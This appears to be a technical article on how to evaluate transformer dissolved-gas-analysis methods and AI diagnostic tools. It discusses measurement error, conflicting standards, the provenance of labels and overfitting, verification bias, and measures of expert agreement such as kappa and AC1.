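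Even with a single fault and clean oil, the measured concentrations are only approximate. Transformers Magazine's *DGA monitor accuracy* (2023) explains that the laboratory must extract the gases from the oil before measuring them, and both steps add error. The international standard for this work recommends a maximum error of 15% for the complete system. Field trials by CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, found commercial monitors with errors of 35% or more, and the average error of some may be closer to 50% than to 15%.

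The article takes one reading in the triangle's D1 zone, for low-energy discharge, and generates many true concentrations that could have produced it. With a 15% error, these spread into the zones for high-energy discharge and mixed faults, and with a 35% error they spread much more widely. Repeating the measurement may not help, because a monitor can give the same wrong reading every time. The borders between the zones are also uncertain, because they are based on earlier samples that had their own errors.

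The error grows at low concentrations. Hosseini cites the IEC's typical figures of 15% at ten times the smallest amount the laboratory can detect and 30% at five times that amount. This affects acetylene most, because a few ppm can cause concern.

A small measurement error could change the diagnosis of T-18. Its ethylene/ethane ratio is 2.97, just below the 3 needed for arcing in the IEEE version of the Rogers method. If the laboratory had measured 286 ppm of ethylene instead of 282, the method would have diagnosed high-energy arcing instead of giving no diagnosis. It would take larger errors to change the triangle's diagnosis of a thermal fault above 700 °C. If the laboratory had overstated methane and ethylene by 15% and understated acetylene by 15%, the true share of acetylene would be 18% instead of 14%, and the triangle would give a mixed fault.

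### Disagreement about whether anything is wrong

The two main standards often disagree even on whether a transformer's gas levels are abnormal, which is the first check. Both compare the level of each gas, and how fast it is rising, with a set of limits. The IEEE guide of 2019 sorts transformers into statuses 1 to 3, from probably normal to probably abnormal, and the IEC standard of 2022 sorts them into typical, alert and alarm.

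According to *Comparison of Dissolved Gas Analysis Interpretation Methods for Power Transformer* (Rahmanda and Suwarno, 2023), the IEEE based its limits on more than a million gas analyses, and the IEC used a different collection of about 20,000. The IEEE limits are the 90th or 95th percentile of the readings in its collection, so a reading above the limit is unusual but does not necessarily mean that the transformer is faulty.

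Rahmanda and Suwarno follow one transformer through 2017. They also include the older 2008 IEEE guide, which some utilities may still have in their procedures.

| Sample | Hydrogen (ppm) | Acetylene (ppm) | IEEE 2019 | IEEE 2008 | IEC 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | below 5 | 15 | status 3 | abnormal | normal |
| June | 98 | 25 | status 3 | normal | abnormal |
| September | 133 | 22 | status 3 | normal | normal |

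The January conflict arose because the limits differ. The IEEE's limits for acetylene range from 1 to 7 ppm, depending on the transformer, whereas 15 ppm is within the IEC's typical range. In June, the rapid rise in hydrogen triggered an alarm under the IEC standard but not under the 2008 IEEE guide, which uses the rise in total combustible gases rather than in each gas. The owner purified the oil in November 2018, and a sample from the following August contained almost none of the fault gases. Rahmanda and Suwarno concluded that the transformer had no active fault.

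In one study of 50 transformers, the IEC standard matched the actual condition in 42, the 2008 IEEE guide in 34 and the 2019 guide in only 16. The researchers attribute the 2019 guide's result mainly to strict limits on changes in gas levels, so most of its errors were probably false alarms.

The answer key behind these scores is itself weak. Rahmanda and Suwarno established the actual condition by electrical tests and internal inspections in some cases, but in others by watching the gas levels after purification, which is close to what the standards do. The scores also do not separate false alarms from missed faults. The IEEE guide is meant for screening, where a false alarm may lead only to another oil sample, but a missed fault can lead to the loss of the transformer. A strict guide could therefore match the actual condition less often and still be more useful.

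Hosseini programmed both standards and ran them on data from four transformers. The transformers' true condition was unknown, so the results show only how the standards differ. The IEEE guide gave one transformer its highest status for almost 20 months before the engineers in charge decided to sample it more often. As Hosseini read it, the IEC standard raised fewer alarms because a gas had to exceed the limits for both its level and its rate of increase. When Hosseini changed the program so that exceeding either limit was enough, the results moved closer to the IEEE's.

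Some of the alarms had little to do with the transformer's condition. The IEEE's limits for increases in acetylene are zero, so random measurement error alone can exceed them about half the time. The results also depended on how often the engineers took samples. For one transformer with hourly readings, using only one reading a month tended to raise the IEEE status and lower the IEC status.

The IEEE guide's limits also depend on the ratio of oxygen to nitrogen in the oil. In one transformer, this ratio drifted across the threshold, and an acetylene level that had been acceptable became a reason for alarm, while carbon dioxide levels that had been too high became acceptable.

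### Where recent AI tools got their labels

Three recent AI tools show how much the source of the labels affects what the final score means.

Nguyen and colleagues combined five standard methods using fuzzy logic, which replaces sharp limits with gradual ones, so a ratio of 2.97 can count as partly low and partly high. In *Transformer fault diagnosis using an efficient simulation-driven variational quantum classifier*, Le, Phung and colleagues (2026) built a classifier for a quantum computer with two quantum bits. They simulated the quantum computer but used real gas readings. Bustamante and colleagues tested a decision tree that uses yes-or-no questions about gas levels and transformer size to judge whether gas from the tap changer has contaminated the oil.

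| Tool | Training labels | Test labels | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-method fuzzy system | 600 samples from field records and earlier studies | 117 inspected cases from IEC TC 10 and 43 samples from an earlier study | 99.4% |
| Quantum classifier | 470 samples from an earlier dataset | 118 inspected cases from IEC TC 10 | 99.15% |
| Tap-changer decision tree | a gas ratio and engineers' judgement | maintenance engineers' judgement | 85.3% |

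The test of the fuzzy system used 117 inspected cases, so it is less circular than the paper's general description of its labels, "standards and expert analysis", suggests. The system was 99.4% accurate, with one case wrong out of 160.

However, Nguyen and colleagues write that they adjusted the fuzzy limits after studying the distribution of all 760 samples, which include the 160 test cases. They had therefore partly fitted the system to its test cases, and it could score lower on new transformers. The paper also compares the fuzzy version of each method with the original. The key gas method scores 58% in its original version and 97.5% in its fuzzy version, but some of the improvement may come from an easier set of samples, because the 58% is for all 760 samples and the 97.5% is for the 160 test cases.

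Nguyen and colleagues also tested the fuzzy system on eight samples from an earlier study, and changed the answer key for two of them. The earlier study had labelled both as partial discharge. The fuzzy system diagnosed one as a thermal fault and the other as a mixed fault, and the paper lists these diagnoses in the column for the "actual fault". The change makes chemical sense. One of the samples had 5,584 ppm of ethylene and only 231 ppm of hydrogen, which is nothing like a partial discharge, and the triangle gives the same diagnoses as the fuzzy system for both. But the paper reports no new inspection of either transformer. If developers change a label whenever there is a good argument for their tool's diagnosis, the tool is very unlikely to score badly, even if some of its diagnoses are wrong.

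Le and colleagues trained and tested their quantum classifier on separate sets of samples from different sources, which is a more demanding test than splitting one dataset at random. The classifier got 117 of the 118 inspected cases right.

The task was easier than a full diagnosis, though. Le and colleagues put low-energy and high-energy discharges into one class, so the classifier never had to tell a spark from a powerful arc. Discharges made up 74 of the 118 test cases, so a program that always answered "discharge" would have scored 63%.

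The classifier's inputs are also only the sample's positions in the Duval triangle and pentagon, not the gas concentrations themselves. It can draw better borders on those charts than Duval did, but it cannot distinguish two different mixtures that land on the same points.

Le and colleagues also compared 12 versions of the quantum circuit, with accuracies from 50% to 99.15%, and reported the best one as their result. Each percentage corresponds to a whole number of cases out of 118, which suggests that they compared the versions on the test set, although the paper states that tuning used only the training data. Picking the best of 12 scores on a small test set somewhat overstates that version's accuracy.

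The classifier's only error was to diagnose partial discharge in a sample that the database lists as a thermal fault below 700 °C. The sample contained about 2,300 ppm of hydrogen, and Le and colleagues argue that partial discharge is a plausible diagnosis. They may be right, and the transformer may have had both faults, but the 117 cases where the classifier and the label agreed would need the same scrutiny.

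The IEC TC 10 cases have become a common test for these tools. Le and colleagues list earlier systems that were tested on 100 to 118 cases, with reported accuracies of 87%, 92%, 95% and 99%. Nguyen and colleagues report 99.15% for their own system, compared with 98.29% for an earlier one tested on 117 cases, a difference of one transformer.

Differences this small are weak evidence of which tool is better. Le and colleagues calculate a 95% confidence interval of 97.46% to 100% for their tool's accuracy, which covers both of those scores. Published scores can also rise over time without the tools getting any better at diagnosing new transformers, if one group after another keeps the designs that do well on the same hundred-odd cases.

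Bustamante and colleagues had no inspection results for most of their transformers, so they compared the decision tree's diagnoses with the opinion of the utility's maintenance engineers. At an earlier stage, the tree had learned from a similar procedure that combined the ratio of acetylene to hydrogen with engineers' knowledge of high-acetylene transformers. Its score of 85.3% therefore mainly measures how well it reproduces engineers' judgement on a new set of transformers.

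On the latest sample from each of 95 transformers, the tree disagreed with the engineers 14 times. Bustamante and colleagues examined each case and thought the tree was probably right in three, where the engineers had called the oil uncontaminated but it contained 21, 100 and 120 ppm of acetylene. These transformers went under surveillance. Bustamante and colleagues counted four of the 14 errors as possibly correct, which raises the tree's accuracy to 89.5%. The fourth seems to be a large transformer with 409 ppm of acetylene, which the tree wrongly classified as uncontaminated but would have classified correctly with some of its branches removed. Removing branches would be a repair to the tree, so this case should not count towards its score.

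Reviewing only the disagreements can raise a tool's score but not lower it. Nobody checked whether the tree and the engineers made the same mistake about any of the other 81 transformers.

Another problem with the labels was that the engineers gave each transformer only one, but the full dataset has 1,161 samples going back to 2004. For nine transformers labelled as contaminated, the earliest samples contained very little acetylene, and the leak had probably not started. When the tree classified those samples as clean, that counted as an error. The tree's accuracy on the full dataset was 83.1%.

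In two other transformers labeled "contaminated", the tree's diagnosis differed from the engineers' on every sample. Acetylene in these transformers had never risen above 6 ppm. Bustamante and colleagues went back to the tap changers' test reports, found no mention of a connection between the oil compartments, and concluded that the engineers' label was wrong.

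## The first view: find out what was physically wrong

People who hold the first view want to score every method, expert and AI against what inspectors find inside the tank. A fault leaves physical damage, such as melted copper in a winding, and that damage is the same whichever interpretation method an engineer prefers.

Their strongest argument is that an inspection doesn't depend on the gas readings. All the interpretation methods start from the same concentrations, so gas from a leaking tap changer can make all of them wrong at once. An inspector looks at the metal and paper, and can show that every method was wrong. Inspection can also reveal causes that gas readings cannot. *Special Report for SC A2 Power Transformers and Reactors* (Rolles, Quintanilla and colleagues, 2026), which summarises the papers for that year's CIGRE conference, includes a case from Jordan. Oil analysis detected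 overheating, but engineers had to look inside to trace it to a deformed tank shunt, a part that controls stray magnetism.

Engineers can open a suspect transformer, or wait until it fails or is retired and then dismantle it. In *Transformer post mortem analysis*, a CIGRE guide to dismantling scrapped units, Lessard and Louwerse consider destructive examination the most conclusive evidence of a transformer's condition. For *Experience with Transformer and Shunt Reactor Failure Investigation*, Ryder, Bajwa and Hooton (2026) reviewed more than 20 years of failures in England and Wales and compared the first investigation of each with what the dismantling showed. According to the summary by Rolles and colleagues, oil tests such as DGA gave the best early warning, but electrical tests were better at identifying the fault.

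### The inspected cases

Most tests of DGA tools against physical evidence use the IEC TC 10 database, which Duval and dePabla (2001) published in *Interpretation of gas-in-oil analysis using new IEC publication 60599*. A year later, Duval combined the database's fault cases with others, for a total of 179 cases, in *A Review of Faults Detectable by Gas-in-Oil Analysis in Transformers*.

| Group | Cases | What inspectors saw |
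|---|---|---|
| Thermal, paper affected | 16 | carbonised paper in seven, brownish paper in five, colour not recorded in four |
| Thermal, oil only | 19 | burnt or broken core laminations, bad contacts, traces of stray currents in bolts, clamps or tank |
| D1 | 25 | carbon tracks, marks of sparks or small arcs, pinholes in paper |
| PD | 9 | wax deposits |
| D2 | 47 | molten copper, extensive damage to windings or other parts |
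| Tap changers | 43 | carbon deposits ("coking") or heat damage in 21, arc damage in eight |
| Additional cases | 20 | various |

The first five groups, 116 cases in all, come from the IEC database. The total of 179 slightly overstates the number of inspected faults, because six of the tap changers were working normally and Duval describes another eight only by how many times they had switched without an oil change. Three of those eight have exactly the same gas readings as three of the normal ones.

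The mix of faults reflects which transformers people open. High-energy discharges outnumber partial discharges five to one, probably because a fault that melts copper tends to stop the transformer and force an investigation. A working fleet may have a very different mix, and a method's overall score on it may also be very different.

The fault cases also include no transformers that someone opened and found to be sound. An evaluator can use the cases to test whether a tool names the right fault, but not to measure how often it raises a false alarm. Duval and dePabla published typical gas levels for equipment in normal service, but that equipment may have faults that nobody has noticed.

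The IEC also used these databases when it revised its standard in 1999 and set new limits for the gas ratios. So the IEC ratios, like the triangle, may score higher on these cases because they were fitted to them.

### What an inspector cannot see

Inspectors infer a hot spot's temperature from the marks it left, which give only a rough indication. For example, carbonised paper shows that the temperature passed 300 °C but not whether it passed 700 °C, so inspectors cannot tell from it whether T2 or T3 is the right answer.

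Some labels rest on little evidence. One of Duval's thermal cases is recorded as "Loose bolts, no visible damage". Someone found loose bolts and inferred that they had produced the heat. If that inference relied partly on the gas readings, the label is not fully independent of the methods it is supposed to test.

Weak discharges may leave no marks. Duval reports that in factory tests, acoustic and electrical sensors often detect partial discharges, but gas analysis and inspection seldom find anything. He cites an estimate that a discharge needs at least 1 to 10 millijoules to damage paper. An AI that correctly reported a weaker discharge would appear wrong when the inspector opened the tank and saw clean insulation.

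Tap changers present the opposite problem, in which the inspector can see a difference that the gases do not show. If the contacts overheat, the hot spot adds ethylene to the acetylene from normal switching, and the mixture can resemble the gas from a powerful arc. These are two of Duval's inspected tap changers, with each gas as a percentage of the three that the triangle uses:

| Inspector's finding | Methane | Ethylene | Acetylene | Triangle |
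|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving contacts starting to coke | 9% | 37% | 54% | D2 |
| Half of the arcing tips burnt away | 12% | 38% | 50% | D2 |

Any tool that sees only these percentages will almost certainly give both the same diagnosis, so it will get one of them wrong. Duval suggests checking how many times the tap changer has switched since its last oil change. If the count is low, a severe arc is more likely than light coking. Before blaming the tool for such an error, an evaluator should check whether it had that count.

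Even a complete dismantling can leave it unclear whether a diagnosis was right. *Closing the loop on health indices* (McGrail and Heywood, 2025) describes a transmission company whose experts had rated the condition of about 800 transformers and reactors. The company replaced 14 of them in one year, took them apart and found that six of the ratings were wrong. One transformer had 350 ppm of ethylene in its oil, a sign of local overheating. The engineers suspected stray currents and fitted resistors to limit them. When that did not help, they suspected the internal shield rings. Dismantling the transformer showed that the heat came from a bad joint in a conductor.

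An evaluator scoring the fault type would mark "thermal fault" as right, but one scoring the cause, which mattered more to the owner, would mark the diagnosis as wrong. Better electrical tests could have led the engineers to the joint in time to repair it on site. Instead, the company scrapped the transformer.

### Waiting for the outcome

Opening a transformer is expensive and can do harm. *Condition Assessment Using Dissolved Gas Analysis on Transmission Power Transformers* (Ngubane, 2024) mentions units that owners took out of service for preventive maintenance and that failed or proved defective immediately afterwards. Waiting for a failure avoids this risk but takes a long time. CIGRE's *Analysis of AC Transformer Reliability* reports 1,204 major failures in more than 425,000 transformer-years, about three a year for every 1,000 transformers. At that rate, a utility with 1,000 transformers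 would wait about 35 years for 100 failures.

Operators also act on the warnings. If an AI warns of arcing and a crew tightens a connection, the transformer may run for another 20 years. Unless the crew recorded what it found, nobody can tell whether the repair prevented a failure, and an evaluator who counts failures will score a correct warning as a false alarm.

Replacing a transformer hides mistakes in the same way. The experts in McGrail and Heywood's account gave one transformer their most urgent rating, mainly because a unit of the same type had failed when its paper insulation wore out. The company replaced it, and the decision would have looked prudent if nobody had dismantled the old unit. The dismantling showed that its windings had a different design from those of the failed unit, and that it didn't have the advanced ageing the experts expected. Had they known this, they would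 have given it a less urgent rating.

Maintenance can remove the evidence too. The experts expected another transformer to last at least 15 more years, but it failed suddenly. Ageing paper releases a compound called 2-furfural into the oil, and an oil change during a 2005 refurbishment had removed the build-up. The experts judged the paper from the new oil, so they thought it was in much better condition than it was.

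### Opening only the suspicious units

Those 14 units cannot show how often the experts' other 780 or so ratings were wrong, because the company used the ratings to decide which units to replace. The same problem arises whenever people use a tool's warnings to help decide which transformers to open.

Suppose an AI flags 100 of a utility's 1,000 transformers as faulty. The utility opens 60 of the flagged units and 10 of the others.

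| | Units | Opened | Faulty when opened | Estimated faulty in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 60 | 45 (75%) | 75 |
| Not flagged | 900 | 10 | 1 (10%) | 90 |

Among the opened units, the AI flagged 45 of the 46 faulty ones, a sensitivity of 98%. But verification bias distorts this figure. The utility opened 60% of the flagged units and only about 1% of the others, so a fault the AI missed had very little chance of being counted.

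The usual correction comes from the researchers Begg and Greenes. It assumes that, within each group, unopened units are faulty at the same rate as opened ones. If 75% of the opened flagged units were faulty, about 75 of the 100 flagged units were. If 10% of the opened unflagged units were faulty, about 90 of the 900 unflagged units were.

corrected sensitivity = 75 / (75 + 90) = 45%

*Anticipating missing reference standard data when planning diagnostic accuracy studies* (Naaktgeboren, de Groot and colleagues, 2016) explains the same calculation as weighting. Each opened unit's weight is the number of units in its group divided by the number opened. An opened flagged unit has a weight of 100/60, or about 1.67, and an opened unflagged unit has a weight of 900/10, or 90.

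The correction raises specificity from 38% to 97%. The AI had passed nine of the 24 sound units the utility opened, but after the correction it passes 810 of an estimated 835. It now appears to miss most faults and raise few false alarms, whereas the uncorrected figures suggested that it missed almost no faults and raised many false alarms. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) shows the same reversal in an invented example of cancer screening, where correction lowers sensitivity from 91% to 57% and raises specificity from 58% to 91%.

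Three quarters of the flagged units that the utility opened were faulty. This is a fair estimate for all the flagged units, without correction, if the AI's flag alone determined which ones the utility opened. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* makes the same point about medical tests, and adds that the estimate fails if doctors also considered other information about the patient when deciding whose results to verify.

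The corrected sensitivity depends on the same assumption, and utilities are unlikely to meet it because they don't dismantle a healthy-looking transformer without a reason. The 10 unflagged units they dismantled may have been noisy or done badly in an electrical test. If so, they were more likely to be faulty than the other 890, and the correction makes the AI look worse than it is. If only nine of the 900 unflagged units were faulty, the true sensitivity would be 75/84, or 89%. The review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* found 48 published methods for correcting verification bias. Some allow for unrecorded reasons that influenced which cases were checked, but they need assumptions about those reasons instead.

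Even if the assumption holds, the estimate of 45% is extremely uncertain, because the one faulty unit among the 10 stands for 90.

| Faulty among the 10 opened | Corrected sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 45% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 3 | 22% |

With one faulty unit in 10, the 95% confidence interval for the share of faulty units runs from 0.3% to 45%. The AI's sensitivity could therefore be anywhere from 16% to 97%, before allowing for any uncertainty about the flagged units.

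Published medical studies have the same weakness. Cronin and Vickers discuss a study of a test for human papillomavirus in which 122 of 435 women had the reference test. The study reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, but a single missed case would have reduced it to 70%. In their simulations of screening, Cronin and Vickers estimated the area under the curve, a measure of how well a test ranks sick people above healthy ones. The estimate from a study of 5,000 people, a tenth of whom had the reference test, was about as precise as the estimate from a study of 100 people who all had it.

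The bias is also common. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* reports that one review found it in 54% of 112 studies from major medical journals. A commentary on *Diagnostic efficacy of fecal markers combined with alarm symptoms* describes a recent example. Only 69 of 347 children with abdominal pain had an endoscopy, and they were chosen partly on the basis of one of the markers under study. A utility creates the same problem whenever it follows its AI's advice about which transformers to open.

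### Opening some units at random

Defenders of the first view can reply that the sampling is at fault, not inspection itself. The utility could open a random sample of the unflagged units. Naaktgeboren and colleagues recommend planning this from the start when checking everyone is impractical. They cite a study of cervical screening in which a random subset of the women with no visible abnormality had the full examination.

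Choosing unflagged units at random makes the assumption behind the correction true for that group, and opening more of them narrows the interval. If the utility opened 100 randomly chosen unflagged units and found 10 faulty, the estimated sensitivity would still be 45%, but the interval would shrink to between 32% and 63%.

Most utilities can't open 100 apparently healthy transformers, so the realistic time to inspect a unit is when it retires or goes in for major service. CIGRE's survey recorded 1,916 retirements, against 1,204 major failures. The retirements amount to between four and five a year for every 1,000 transformers. At that rate, one utility with 1,000 units would need about 22 years to collect 100 retired units, while 20 such utilities together would need just over a year. The utilities would have to record the AI's diagnosis before each unit left service and agree on what the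 people dismantling it should look for.

Retired units are not a random sample either, because they tend to be old and their owners may have retired them because they were in poor condition. Units removed because a substation closes or needs more capacity are probably closer to a random sample. Service visits offer a wider choice of units, but crews see less of each one because they can reach bolts and contacts more easily than the inside of a winding.

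A cheaper option is to open only the flagged units and watch the others for a year or two. Medical researchers do something similar. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans in which 57 of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal results had the reference test, and the researchers judged the other 74 by follow-up. According to the review, using a better reference for positive results than for negative ones makes both sensitivity and specificity look too high. The error could be large for transformers, because a slow fault can easily go a year without causing a failure, and the evaluator would count that unit as sound.

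### An alarm that came early

Timing also affects the score when an AI detects a fault before the classical methods do. Pirker, Darmann and colleagues' CIGRE paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Classical Methods in DGA Interpretation* (2026), describes a fault that developed in a working transformer. The classical methods identified it at a relatively advanced stage, after the gases had exceeded the established thresholds. The AI models detected abnormal behaviour earlier, from small changes in several gases at once.

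If an evaluator had judged the AI's alarm against the thresholds on the day it was raised, the alarm would have counted as false. An inspection might have shown that it was correct, if the damage was already visible. If the operator had repaired the transformer straight away, the gases might never have crossed the thresholds, and the alarm would have remained recorded as an error.

The evaluator could instead wait and credit the AI if the thresholds are crossed later, but must then choose how long to wait. A short wait penalises the earliest warnings, but a long one rewards a tool that flags everything, since some of the transformers it flags will eventually develop faults. The evaluator also cannot tell from one transformer with a known fault how many healthy ones the same models would have flagged. Rolles and colleagues summarise an Israeli study that compared several health indexes, which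 combine many measurements into one rating, with real failures. The more sensitive indexes detected failures early but raised more false alarms, and the conservative ones missed early deterioration.

A second study with two of the same researchers had less favourable results for early detection. Udeh, Pirker and Prossegger (2026), in *Characterizing the Moderate-Class Diagnostic Bottleneck in ML-Based Transformer Defect Diagnosis*, trained nine models on 1,097 samples that experts had labelled normal, moderate or faulty. The model with the best overall score classified 20 of the 24 moderate cases in the validation set as normal. Udeh and colleagues attribute this to the moderate cases' gas levels, which overlap heavily with those of normal transformers, and recommend tracking the gases over time. But the labels were expert judgements, so the 20 errors are disagreements with experts, and some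 of those transformers may have had nothing wrong with them.

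## The second view: let experts agree on the answer

Engineers will never open most of the transformers that an AI adviser assesses, so they can't check its diagnosis against the transformer's actual condition. People who hold the second view have a panel of specialists build the answer key. They argue that the considered agreement of competent judges is the best key available in these cases.

A panel can judge every transformer in a fleet, including healthy ones that no utility would dismantle, so it avoids verification bias. Its members can use evidence that the interpretation methods leave out, such as electrical tests and repair history. They can also correct each other's mistakes. Suppose three experts each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. At least two of them will be right about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). When all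 three agree, their answer will be right about 98% of the time. The benefit shrinks if the experts tend to make the same mistakes.

Evaluators can't build much of an answer key if the experts rarely agree, so they measure inter-rater reliability, the extent to which raters give the same answer for the same cases.

### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is the percentage of cases on which two raters agree, but raters who guess will also agree on some cases. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

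kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

The raters can be methods instead of people. The table below compares the Rogers and three-ratio methods on the 22 transformers that Wajid and colleagues studied. It counts all their "T" codes as thermal, all their "D" codes as electrical, and both "NI" (not identified) and the undefined "NR" as no fault named.

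| | Three-ratio: thermal | Three-ratio: electrical | Three-ratio: none named | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogers: thermal | 11 | 1 | 2 | 14 |
| Rogers: electrical | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rogers: none named | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| Total | 14 | 5 | 3 | 22 |

The methods agree on 11 + 1 + 1 = 13 transformers, or 59%. But each method diagnoses a thermal fault in 14 of the 22, so they would agree on "thermal" by chance in 14/22 × 14/22, or 40%, of cases. Adding the chance agreement on the other two answers brings the total to 46%.

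kappa = (0.591 − 0.459) / (1 − 0.459) = 0.24

So the two methods achieve about a quarter of the agreement that was possible beyond chance. With only 22 transformers, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly −0.1 to 0.6. Leaving out the one transformer with an "NR" in these two columns raises kappa slightly, to 0.30. If the methods must agree on the exact code, such as T2 or T3, they match on only seven transformers and kappa falls to 0.17.

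A widely used scale by the statisticians Landis and Koch calls a kappa between 0.21 and 0.40 "fair". Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, caution that such values have no direct connection with clinical usefulness, and that the same level of agreement can be enough in one setting but not in another.

### When one answer dominates

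In 1990, Feinstein and Cicchetti pointed out that kappa can be low even when raters agree on nearly everything. Shankar and Bangdiwala give worked examples in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (2014). The table below presents three of these examples as if two experts had each sorted 100 transformers into sound and faulty. The last column shows an alternative coefficient, explained after the table.

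| Fleet | Both say sound | Experts differ | Both say faulty | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly mixed | 40 | 15 | 45 | 85% | 50% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Mostly sound | 80 | 15 | 5 | 85% | 78% | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| Nearly all sound | 90 | 10 | 0 | 90% | 90.5% | −0.05 | 0.89 |

In the mostly sound fleet, one expert calls 90 units sound and the other calls 85 sound. Chance agreement is therefore 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 78%. Agreement could exceed chance by at most 22 percentage points, and the experts exceed it by seven.

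The low kappa reflects a real problem, although it is usually called a paradox. Of the 20 transformers here that at least one expert called faulty, the experts agreed on only five. In the fleet where nearly all units were sound, they never agreed on a fault. Cicchetti and Feinstein suggested reporting agreement separately for each answer. For the mostly sound fleet, agreement is 2 × 80/(90 + 85), or 91%, on sound units and 2 × 5/(10 + 15), or 40%, on faulty ones. A utility that wants an answer key for faults needs the 40% figure.

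Kappa can also be higher when raters differ more in how often they give each answer. In two more of Shankar and Bangdiwala's examples, the raters agree on 60% of cases. Kappa is 0.13 when one rater gives the first answer 60 times out of 100 and the other gives it 70 times. It is 0.26 when the second rater gives that answer only 30 times, because chance agreement is lower.

Chance-corrected agreement can also be low when experts agree on most cases, if nearly every case is faulty. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) had pairs of medical experts check 114 passages from chatbots' answers to medical questions for factual errors. An earlier reader or a language model had already flagged nearly all of the passages. The experts agreed on 81% of them, but the chance-corrected coefficient was only 0.05. In 90 of their 92 agreements, both experts had found an error, so there was little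 evidence that they could agree on which passages were sound.

### What the other coefficients change

Cohen's kappa works for two raters. Fleiss' kappa allows more, but needs the same number of ratings for every case. It calculates chance agreement from how often the whole group uses each answer. Krippendorff's alpha, which Cecil and Freedman used, can handle missing ratings. It can also treat some disagreements as smaller than others, so that a disagreement between T2 and T3 counts for less than one between T1 and T3.

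Gwet's AC1 estimates chance agreement differently from kappa. If raters choose between two answers and give one of them in a proportion p of cases, AC1 estimates chance agreement as 2p(1 − p). This estimate never exceeds 50% and falls towards zero as one answer becomes dominant, while kappa's estimate rises towards 100%. AC1 therefore stays close to the plain percentage agreement when one answer dominates.

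Agreement between the Rogers and three-ratio results is 0.24 by Cohen's kappa, 0.22 by Fleiss' kappa, 0.24 by Krippendorff's alpha and 0.45 by AC1. A researcher who wanted to present the methods as reasonably consistent could report only AC1. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, one pair of clinicians diagnosing a personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757. The paper calls these values "moderate" and "substantial" on the Landis and Koch scale, but Geijer and colleagues consider that scale inappropriate for AC1.

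AC1 avoids the paradox but obscures the underlying problem, giving 0.89 for the two experts who never agreed on a fault. Geijer and colleagues suggest reporting at least two coefficients, and *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* recommends also checking agreement for each category.

### Voting, combining and discussing

When experts or methods disagree, the evaluator needs a rule for turning their answers into one label. For T-18, the table from Wajid and colleagues lists four thermal faults, an arc, a partial discharge and one "not identified". A majority vote on the type of fault gives the label "thermal". A vote on exact codes ends in a tie between T2 and T3, with two votes each. If the rule is to report an electrical fault whenever any method finds one, the label is "electrical".

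**Majority vote** is the simplest rule, but even a large, experienced panel can fail to reach a majority. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma*, eight pathologists with a median of 34 years' experience examined 792 skin lesions. They were unanimous on 53.5%, and at least five agreed on another 37.4%. The most experienced pathologist alone chose the reference label for the other 72 lesions, which had divided the panel most.

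**Composite references** combine several tests by a fixed rule. *Accuracy of parasitological and immunological tests for the screening of human schistosomiasis* (Beltrame, Guerriero and colleagues, 2017) compared tests for this worm infection in 373 patients, mostly asylum seekers from Africa. Finding the worm's eggs under a microscope proves the infection, but microscopy misses many cases. The composite rule counted patients as infected if microscopy found eggs or if at least two of the four tests under study were positive.

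| | Scored against microscopy | Scored against the composite |
|---|---|---|
| Patients counted as infected | 65 | 144 |
| Rapid antibody test: sensitivity | 94% | 96% |
| Rapid antibody test: specificity | 62% | 83% |
| ELISA antibody test: sensitivity | 82% | 71% |
| ELISA antibody test: specificity | 84% | 99.6% |

The composite probably corrects many of microscopy's misses. But the 79 additional infections depend entirely on the four tests under study, so each test was judged partly against its own results. Beltrame and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and add that three of the four tests detect antibodies, so the errors of those three may be related. A composite of DGA methods would have the same flaw if the AI's own diagnosis counted as one of the votes.

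**Adjudication** settles disputed labels by discussion or by asking a further expert. *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* (Duggan, Reicher and colleagues, 2021) compared it with voting on 1,100 chest X-rays. Two separate panels of three radiologists read every image. The researchers had no independent evidence of the correct labels, so they measured whether the two panels would produce the same answer key. The figures are Krippendorff's alpha.

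| Finding | Single readers | Majority vote | Positive if any reader says so | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudy area in the lung | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

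The best rule depends on why the readers disagree. A fracture is easy to overlook but hard to dispute once a colleague points it out, so a single positive reading is usually enough. With fluid in the lungs, readers see the same faint marks but disagree about whether they are enough to count, and discussion helped them agree on a threshold. For transformers, a carbon track that only one specialist spotted in a photograph is more like the fracture, while a gas ratio near a limit is more like the fluid.

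Discussion is most useful when it brings in new evidence. In one case, most of a panel thought the heart was a normal size until the dissenting reader measured it against the width of the chest and convinced the others. The readers did not know each other's identities, which reduces the influence of seniority. Geijer and colleagues also describe this influence as a weakness of consensus scoring.

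The panels settled 88% of their disagreements within two rounds, but experts can agree on a wrong answer. After discussing the same possible collapsed lung, the two panels reached opposite conclusions, so at least one panel's consensus was wrong.

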